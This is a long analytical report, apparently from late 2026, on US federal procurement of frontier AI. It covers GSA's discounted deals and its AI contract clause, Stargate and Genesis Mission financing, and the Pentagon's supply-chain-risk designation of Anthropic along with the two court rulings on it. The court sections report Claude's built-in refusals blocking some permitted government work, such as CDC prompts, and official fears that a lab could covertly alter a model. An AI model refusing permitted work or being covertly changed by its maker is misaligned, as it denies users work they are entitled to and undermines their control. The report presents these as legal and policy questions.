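The 2025 offers were almost certainly below cost, because a dollar cannot cover running a model for thousands of people. Below-cost selling is predatory only when a company uses it to drive out rivals and then raises prices to recover its losses. A single lab would struggle to do this while several others are selling to the same agencies at similar prices. The greater risk is to small companies that cannot afford to give away a year of computing, and customers never learn what those companies might have offered.

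GSA defends the deals by saying they expand choice, increase competition and save money. It attributes about $1.4 billion in savings to its AI agreements, or $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees, but its announcement doesn't include the method behind the estimate. If GSA compared the nominal fees with list prices, the figure is probably too high, since few agencies would have bought so much AI at full price. For example, an agency that gets 10,000 licences for a dollar, but would otherwise have paid for 500, has saved the price of 500.

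The argument about choice is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic now charge by use, at different discounts, while Google still charges 47 cents, so an agency that dislikes its token bill can switch to another lab. The labs have not changed their prices together, which is evidence that they are not acting as a bloc in this part of their business.

Early 2027 will be a better test, because the offers from Google, xAI and Perplexity all end in February or March. If all three switch to charging by use, agencies will lose their cheap alternatives within a few weeks. Even that would not prove coordination, because suppliers have been making the same change for private customers, as Wilkinson notes.

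### Ideological bias and "any lawful Government purpose"

The government attaches political conditions to civilian sales. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as targeting models with "ideological biases or social agendas". GSA officials cited the policy in August 2025, when they put the first three labs on the schedule. In December the White House budget office added disclosure and documentation requirements for suppliers.

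GSA then set out to write the policy into its contracts. It circulated a draft clause in January 2026 and a fuller one in March, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. The system could not have refused a request because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", although the supplier would not have had to retrain its model. The clause would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

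This was the civilian version of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* concluded that it would override suppliers' safety policies, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked the draft to the order against Anthropic. The timing suggests a connection, but GSA had begun circulating a clause the month before that order. The March draft also made an exception if an agency and its supplier agreed to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a lab with enough bargaining power might have kept its usage limits.

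The same draft would have required suppliers to use open formats, avoid creating "vendor dependencies" and provide tools for exporting all government data. It would also have barred them from training models on those data for other customers. These terms would have made it easier to leave a supplier, though the parties could have negotiated the portability rules away too.

After industry objections, GSA published a narrower version in June. It limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in each contract, and dropped a reference to "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an ideological dogma. The new version still drew more than 75 comments, summarised in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency had no authority to impose it across the government and that a platform company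 could not take responsibility for models it did not control. The chipmaker Nvidia objected that the duties could apply to publishers of free models who never see government data.

Contractors also doubted that anyone could guarantee political neutrality. The trade group ACT (2026) asked GSA to disclose in advance how it would test models for bias, and to clarify that ordinary decisions about training data would not count as violations. The request was reasonable, since suppliers need to know what standard they are expected to meet.

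GSA issued the clause with further changes in late September 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes those changes.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Clause as issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Purposes and scope set in the contract | No reported change from June |
| Political content | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", with diversity policies as the example | No favouring of "ideological dogmas", without the example | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
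| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |

The clause is in force as a class deviation, a departure from GSA's ordinary regulations that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. GSA planned to include it in a November update of the schedule contracts, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A formal rule will follow, with another round of public comment.

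Wiley notes that the clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service. However, the June licence appears to have survived, so a lab's usage limits should hold in civilian contracts wherever they do not contradict the clause or the agreed scope of work. On the terms-of-use test, the labs kept more control than the March draft would have left them, helped by a large part of the technology industry, which objected for its own reasons.

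Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law expert, greeted the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". But the executive order still binds agencies, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase GSA has left vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, fears that officials could use it to exclude companies whose models produce content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the shorter clause leaves less room for political abuse but still lets an official try to coerce a supplier.

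The power to suspend a model at any time makes that pressure more credible. The pressure could also affect users outside government, because the duty of accuracy and objectivity covers how suppliers design and train their models, and labs generally sell the same underlying models to everyone. A lab that retrained a model to satisfy a federal agency would probably change the answers its private customers receive.

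## Stargate and the Energy Department's Genesis Mission

Losing every civilian agency as a customer would cost a lab a few per cent of its revenue. Losing computing power would do far more damage, because a lab needs it to train new models and serve existing customers. The federal government's control of land, permits and trade policy affects how fast companies can get computing power. Stargate, a private programme to build computing capacity for OpenAI, relies on federal help in these areas. The Genesis Mission, a federal research programme, has signed agreements with all four labs.

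### A $500 billion plan

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle, the database and cloud company, stood beside him. The partners said they would form a new company and spend up to $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations. The fourth founding investor was MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

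The US government announced no funding of its own. Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help the partners build power plants quickly. Elon Musk, who was then advising the president and owned xAI, wrote on X that the partners did not have the money.

Musk's doubts about Stargate had some basis. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the new company had yet to complete a deal for a single data centre. Most construction since then has been done under separate contracts, in which other companies borrow the money and own the equipment, and OpenAI pays to use it.

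Oracle holds the largest of the early contracts, for 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at a reported price of about $300 billion over five years. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle has to pay for construction long before OpenAI's payments cover the cost, and investors have worried about its debts. On 20 November 2026 the company said it had all the money it needed to fulfill the contract, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). It had sold stock and bonds that month and arranged financing from its suppliers.

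Sina reported that SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI itself. A SoftBank subsidiary also builds data centres for OpenAI to rent. The capital therefore comes mainly from private investors and lenders, along with MGX's backers in Abu Dhabi.

### What the partners have built

Parts of the first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, were running early work for OpenAI by July 2025. In September, OpenAI announced five more American sites with Oracle and SoftBank, including one in New Mexico, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, an entry in the research group's data centre directory, lists the New Mexico site as under construction, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. Epoch AI projects that by the end of 2028 the site will have computing power equivalent to about 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip used to train many of the leading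 models of 2023 and 2024.

OpenAI made its most ambitious commitment in August 2026, when it signed a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Ohio. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build and own the campus on the site of a former uranium processing plant. SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The Wall Street Journal expects the buildings to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

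The original four-year plan ends in January 2029. In Ohio, the first 800 megawatts, less than a tenth of the site's planned power supply, should start up in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to continue through 2032. The project was already under strain before that lease. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) summarised an assessment by the trade publication Datacenter Knowledge, which concluded that Stargate faced serious risks and that its organisers still had to prove they could turn a $500 billion idea into working infrastructure.

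### What the federal government supplies

Most federal help for data centres is open to any large developer, but some of it depends on an official's decision about a particular project. That discretion gives the government more power over a company, because officials can withhold help from it without changing a law or hurting anyone else.

| Type of help | What the government has done | Who can get it |
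|---|---|---|
| Permits | A July 2025 executive order speeds up federal reviews of data centres that need more than 100 megawatts | Any large developer |
| Tax | A July 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in its first year of use | Any company |
| Tariffs | Trump exempted chips for American data centres from a 25% tariff on some advanced chips in January 2026 | Any importer that qualifies |
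| Federal land | The Energy Department offers parts of its sites for data centres and power plants | Developers that the department selects |
| Power | Trump's trade deal with Japan provides money for the Ohio power plant | Projects that the president selects |
| Export licences | The Commerce Department authorises sales of advanced chips to the UAE | Buyers that the department approves |

The Ohio campus relies on discretionary government help more than any other site. The old uranium plant, at Portsmouth in Pike County, has been an Energy Department site since the 1950s. In February 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a $33 billion gas-fired power plant there, to be run by SB Energy. It was among the first projects under Japan's trade deal with the United States, in which Japan promised to invest $550 billion in return for lower tariffs. The deal lets the US president choose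 the projects. Neither government is lending to OpenAI, but the president's choice of this project helped fund the electricity supply for the company's largest campus.

The government has even more control over the site in the UAE. In May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. American law requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips there, because officials fear that China could obtain or use them. Six months after the announcement, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. In exchange for access to American technology, the UAE agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home.

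The UAE's position also gives Washington some influence over Stargate's funding. The same sheikh chairs MGX, which helped to found Stargate, and the firm that needs the chip licences. If the Commerce Department stopped approving chips for Abu Dhabi, MGX might become less willing to pay for data centres in America. But withdrawing would also put the UAE's own AI plans at risk, so neither side can easily end the arrangement.

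### The dispute over a federal backstop

A loan guarantee is a promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. It may never cost the guarantor anything, but it lowers the borrower's interest rate from the start. On $100 billion of debt, for example, a rate two percentage points lower would save $2 billion a year. A company that relied on a federal guarantee would also have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government.

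On 5 November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government would help finance its chips. She spoke of a "backstop" and a guarantee. Within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that her use of the word had confused matters.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded the next day that there would be no federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five companies making frontier models, so if one failed, others would take its place. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, but he supported guarantees for chip factories, which he considered a separate question. He put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, roughly 70 times its annualized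 revenue at the time.

In a letter to the White House on 27 October, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had asked the administration to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and server makers. He also recommended grants, loans or loan guarantees to expand American manufacturing of the equipment that AI infrastructure needs. Altman's denial was accurate about guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres, but the letter made it less reassuring, because the company had asked for a subsidy that would have made those data centres cheaper and for guarantees that would have helped its suppliers.

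Friar's original remark was also closer to official policy than the reaction suggested. In his July 2025 order on permits, Trump had directed the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data-centre projects, with loan guarantees as one option.

For the Ohio lease, OpenAI got a guarantee from Nvidia instead. According to Deutscher, Nvidia is supporting the credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts and may extend that support to the whole campus. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant, Nvidia will reportedly cover the losses. If SB Energy then has to sell the site, Nvidia will make up any shortfall in its value, up to $105 billion, which is more than twice OpenAI's annualized revenue. Nvidia is also buying $1.5 billion of SB Energy's shares.

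Nvidia has an obvious motive for the deal, since the campus will be full of its chips. On the money test, the deal counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company got a very large guarantee without going to the Treasury. However, OpenAI now depends heavily on Nvidia, which needs export licences from the Commerce Department for much of its foreign business. A government that wanted to pressure OpenAI could try to do so through Nvidia.

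Stargate has spread the risk of OpenAI failing well beyond its own shareholders, which weakens Sacks's argument for refusing a bailout. Oracle's bondholders, SoftBank and Nvidia would lose money if OpenAI could not pay, and a future administration might rescue OpenAI to protect them. Federal lending has already reached the wider industry through the Export-Import Bank, a federal agency that helps foreign customers buy American goods. TNW's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* mentions billions of dollars from the bank for AI infrastructure built in the United States. Officials have also discussed taking shares in OpenAI, which would give the government a say in the company as well as a share of its risk.

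### What the labs signed with the Energy Department

The Genesis Mission began with an executive order in November 2025 and aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, leads it. The department's web page *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the shared platform at the centre of the project, which will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets. A scientist might use it to have a model propose a new material, test the idea in a simulation and then schedule a physical experiment.

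On 18 December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as signatories, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The agreements are memorandums of understanding, which normally record an intention to work together and leave payment and detailed duties to later contracts. The department also said that anything made for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", meaning that it should not depend on one company's technology. This should make it easier to replace a supplier.

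By early June 2026, the Genesis Mission partner list on the Department of Energy website had grown to more than sixty names. It still included all 24 original signatories except Anthropic. The department gave no reason for the removal, but Trump's February order against the company is by far the most likely explanation.

That order also affected existing work in the laboratories. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available to staff throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear-weapons lab with nearly 10,000 researchers. Idaho National Laboratory was testing Claude for programming. Agencies had six months to stop using Anthropic's products, according to FedScoop.

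Anthropic was involved again by October. On 8 October, the White House announced that eleven companies, including Anthropic, had pledged $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission Consortium, the body through which outside organisations take part. Anthropic may have wanted to repair its relations with the administration, but OpenAI and Google also pledged support, and neither had been expelled.

### Who pays for Genesis

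Here the labs are giving to the government, the reverse of an ordinary contract. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists the largest pledges. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page gives the company's own figure and a three-year term for the commitment.

| Company | Pledge in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion |
| AMD, a rival chipmaker | $500 million |
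| OpenAI | $200 million |
| Anthropic | $150 million |
| Google and six others | About $550 million between them |

The last row is the total minus the named pledges. xAI signed a memorandum in December and was still on the partner list in June, but Wilkinson does not name it as a donor.

OpenAI's $200 million pledge equals the most the Pentagon could pay it under the 2025 prototype agreement, and is about a hundred times what the Pentagon had committed by March 2026. The two sums are not quite comparable, because the October pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, which have no value until scientists use them. Companies also usually value such donations at their own list prices, so the cost to the donor may be much lower than the stated amount.

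Earlier contributions followed the same pattern. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) counted more than $800 million in support from consortium members. This support included access to models, cloud services and scientific expertise, and some direct funding. By then the consortium included all seventeen national laboratories, five nuclear-weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies.

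Public money goes mainly to research projects. The department committed more than $320 million in December 2025 and invited applications for another $293 million in March, according to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. In July the White House extended the effort to more than fifteen agencies, according to its *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). Some of the money may reach companies, because large teams applying for the $293 million had to include a private partner. Wilkinson found that companies took part in more of the first 278 awards than universities, national laboratories or any other group. The department had selected 297 projects by October, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

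A lab could therefore earn back some of its donation from research teams that choose its model. As with the one-dollar offers to civilian agencies, the bigger commercial reward probably comes later, because scientists who build their experiments around free credits may pay to keep using the model when the credits run out.

Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis. If the reports are right, donated computing could replace part of the department's ordinary science funding, and laboratories would rely more on companies that can stop donating.

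### Access to laboratories and data

The labs gain access to scientists and records they could not easily find elsewhere. Anthropic says Claude could draw on fifty years of Energy Department research, suggest new experiments and find patterns people may have missed in old data. The company also proposes to help with nuclear energy, drug discovery and early warning of pandemics. Training its next model on those records would be worth much more to a lab than having a model consult them during a project, but the department's December announcement gives no lab permission to train on its data.

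Signing a memorandum does not by itself give a company access to the Department of Energy's data. According to Converge Digest, the executive order calls for strict cybersecurity and control over who can see the data. A dedicated department team brings in new partners and connects them to the platform. Each project will probably need its own agreement on data and on who owns any discovery.

Much of the cooperation started before Genesis. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear-weapons laboratories. Running the model on a government machine lets scientists use it on sensitive problems without sending their data to OpenAI. As a result, OpenAI sees less of how they use it, a difficulty AI labs also face on the Pentagon's classified networks.

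Genesis also relies on private companies for hardware. A March 2026 presentation by the Department of Energy (2026) lists new laboratory supercomputers built in partnership with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle's cloud business. None of the four frontier labs is listed as a partner in those machines or depends on them to train its commercial models.

### What the government could withhold

The federal government could slow OpenAI's growth by refusing discretionary help, and it could do the most damage in Ohio. The campus planned there would have more power than all the Stargate sites OpenAI had announced by September 2025. Trouble over the land or the Japanese money could delay it by years. The effect would take time to appear, though, because the first computers will not start before 2028.

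OpenAI has alternatives in the meantime. Texas largely regulates the grid that serves the company's sites there, and OpenAI needs no export licence to buy chips for use in the United States. In late 2025 it also agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. To stop OpenAI from growing, the government would have to obstruct private landlords, state regulators and several cloud providers at once, and many of the available measures would also harm OpenAI's rivals. Losing the Abu Dhabi site would be a setback, but that site is much smaller than the American ones.

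Stargate has not given OpenAI exclusive access to presidential support or computing power. Anthropic has secured enormous amounts of capacity from Google, Amazon and SpaceX without joining Stargate, and Google builds data centres with its own money and chips. xAI's first big training site, in Memphis, was running in 2024, before Trump announced Stargate. The general tax, tariff and permit measures help all these companies. A lab that lost access to federal land would be at a disadvantage but could still grow, as OpenAI's competitors have shown.

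Anthropic was missing from the Genesis Mission's partner list for at least part of 2026, yet its stock-market listing went ahead in November. The Energy Department still had three other frontier labs on the list. Signing up rivals in parallel made it easy for the government to drop one of them.

The labs would find it harder to replace the government's knowledge of nuclear weapons. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, on a filter that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Much of the information needed to judge which questions are dangerous is secret, so a lab that lost this help could not get it from a private company.

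## Anthropic's refusal of the "any lawful use" term

Anthropic almost certainly lost its place on the Energy Department's partner list because of a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would accept this only with two exceptions. The government's response went far beyond cancelling a contract. Two federal courts have since ruled on that response, one for Anthropic and one for the Pentagon.

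### The two exceptions

The most detailed account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Rita Lin issued it on 27 August without a trial. Both sides had agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for the legal website Lawfare.

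By January 2026 Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were looser than its rules for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they had always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the conditions for an attack and launch a weapon on its own.

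These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. For a long time, the Pentagon did not seem to mind them. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed the July 2025 prototype agreement.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. From December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

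Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

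On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. His memorandum included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Exempting Anthropic would now have meant departing from a policy that applied to every supplier.

Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for a role in approving military operations.

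The other incident involved a military operation abroad, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in the operation by a contractor that press reports named as Palantir. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

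### From ultimatum to blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said his many other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses".

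Hegseth threatened Anthropic with two penalties that were hard to reconcile. He could designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that its product endangered national security, and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he could obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

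Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain-risk designation and prohibited every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

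Hegseth's ban was potentially the most damaging measure. Read literally, it would have made Amazon and Google, which do business with both the Pentagon and Anthropic, choose between the two. Anthropic, which had just lost its government customers, might then have lost the computers it used to serve its other customers.

Civilian agencies that had taken no part in the argument about weapons began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS". The Treasury, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others soon followed.

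Michael finished the Pentagon's formal justification, a four-page memorandum, on Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of them on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said, "I think we are very close here." On 5 or 6 March (the two courts give different dates), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

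### Two laws on supply-chain risk

Hegseth made two designations at once, under separate laws. Both laws let officials exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a government contractor, but they require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The courts disagreed largely because of differences between the two laws.

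| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A measure Congress drafted in 2010 to protect military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The defence secretary | The head of an agency |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
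| What it protects | National-security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | A wider range of information technology |
| Safeguard before the decision | Consultation with officials and notice to Congress | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which the agency can delay in an emergency |
| Where a supplier can sue | An ordinary federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |

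Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases. The California case, filed on 9 March, covered the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. The D.C. case covered only the section 4713 designation.

### The California ruling

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stopped the government from enforcing the measures at issue in the California case. Trump's order and Hegseth's ban had been in force for 27 days. The injunction removed the legal force of the ban on civilian use, which helps explain how Claude returned to the General Services Administration's price list. It did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

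Lin's final ruling in August went against the government on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional arguments, that the president had no authority to issue his order, because the company had not made the case for it.

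Lin held that section 3252 targets covert attacks by hostile parties, and that a supplier that openly insists on a contract term, however stubbornly, is not an "adversary". Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. The law also requires the letters to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, and Hegseth's did not.

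The government's technical case changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it, that the model could not change by itself, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version before approving it. A week later Michael had dropped the claim about interference during operations and warned instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version.

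By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It now argued only that it did not trust Anthropic in particular. Lin found this unconvincing, partly because the government kept looking for ways to work with the company. If officials had feared sabotage, Michael would have had little reason to pursue a new contract the day after the designation.

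### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic did worse in Washington, where a panel of three judges refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In a passage quoted by Fox News, the panel described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and acknowledged that it raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

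The same D.C. Circuit judges ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Neomi Rao joined it; both are Trump appointees. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented.

The majority based its argument on Anthropic's control over Claude's behavior. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The majority noted that these built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. It reasoned that a company that shapes a product this way can "manipulate" its design so as to "deny" its function, which section 4713 covers.

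The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch" for Claude. The majority replied that the company trains every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that needs regular updates is therefore still exposed to the supplier's choices, even if the supplier can't alter or disable the version already installed.

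This is a better argument than the one Michael started with, because it does not depend on secret access. The Pentagon's testing partly addresses it. Testers can find out whether a new version refuses the tasks they plan to give it, but they cannot try every situation that might arise in a war. But the same limit applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. All three companies train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reasoning would allow a defence secretary to designate any of them.

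At least one of the refusals was also less serious than it sounds. In 2025 Claude would not answer some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem and that nothing in the record suggested the agency was dissatisfied.

Henderson read the statute more narrowly. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean something similarly deceptive. In her view, Congress did not intend the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also wrote that under the ruling, Anthropic's replacement would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

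The wording of the law gives each side some support. In 2018, Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. Both choices favour the majority. But a law about securing supply chains is an odd way to settle an open disagreement over contract terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, while congressional records point to a different kind of threat.

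The majority also held that any mistake the Pentagon made by acting before it heard from Anthropic was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. The company received the supporting documents on 19 March and replied, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. This reasoning would be more persuasive if someone other than Hegseth had reviewed the decision, since he had announced in February that it was final.

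The two courts disagree most directly about motive. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for publicly supporting AI regulation. Lin had better evidence for her view. Michael's memorandum lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the factors that raised the risk. Government lawyers also argued in California that Anthropic could secretly alter its model whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing on 27 February would not have removed the risk, and the refusal to sign cannot fully explain the designation.

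Both rulings can still stand, because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

| Measure | What it covered | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Claude by every federal agency | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors | All business between military suppliers and Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government has conceded that no statute authorised it |
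| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in national-security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, including through contractors | In force |

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to a summary in a civil rights case database, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit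 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### A private veto or a public punishment

The Pentagon's best argument is more about democracy than sabotage. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress can investigate both, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. case. Its lawyer, Joel Thayer, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

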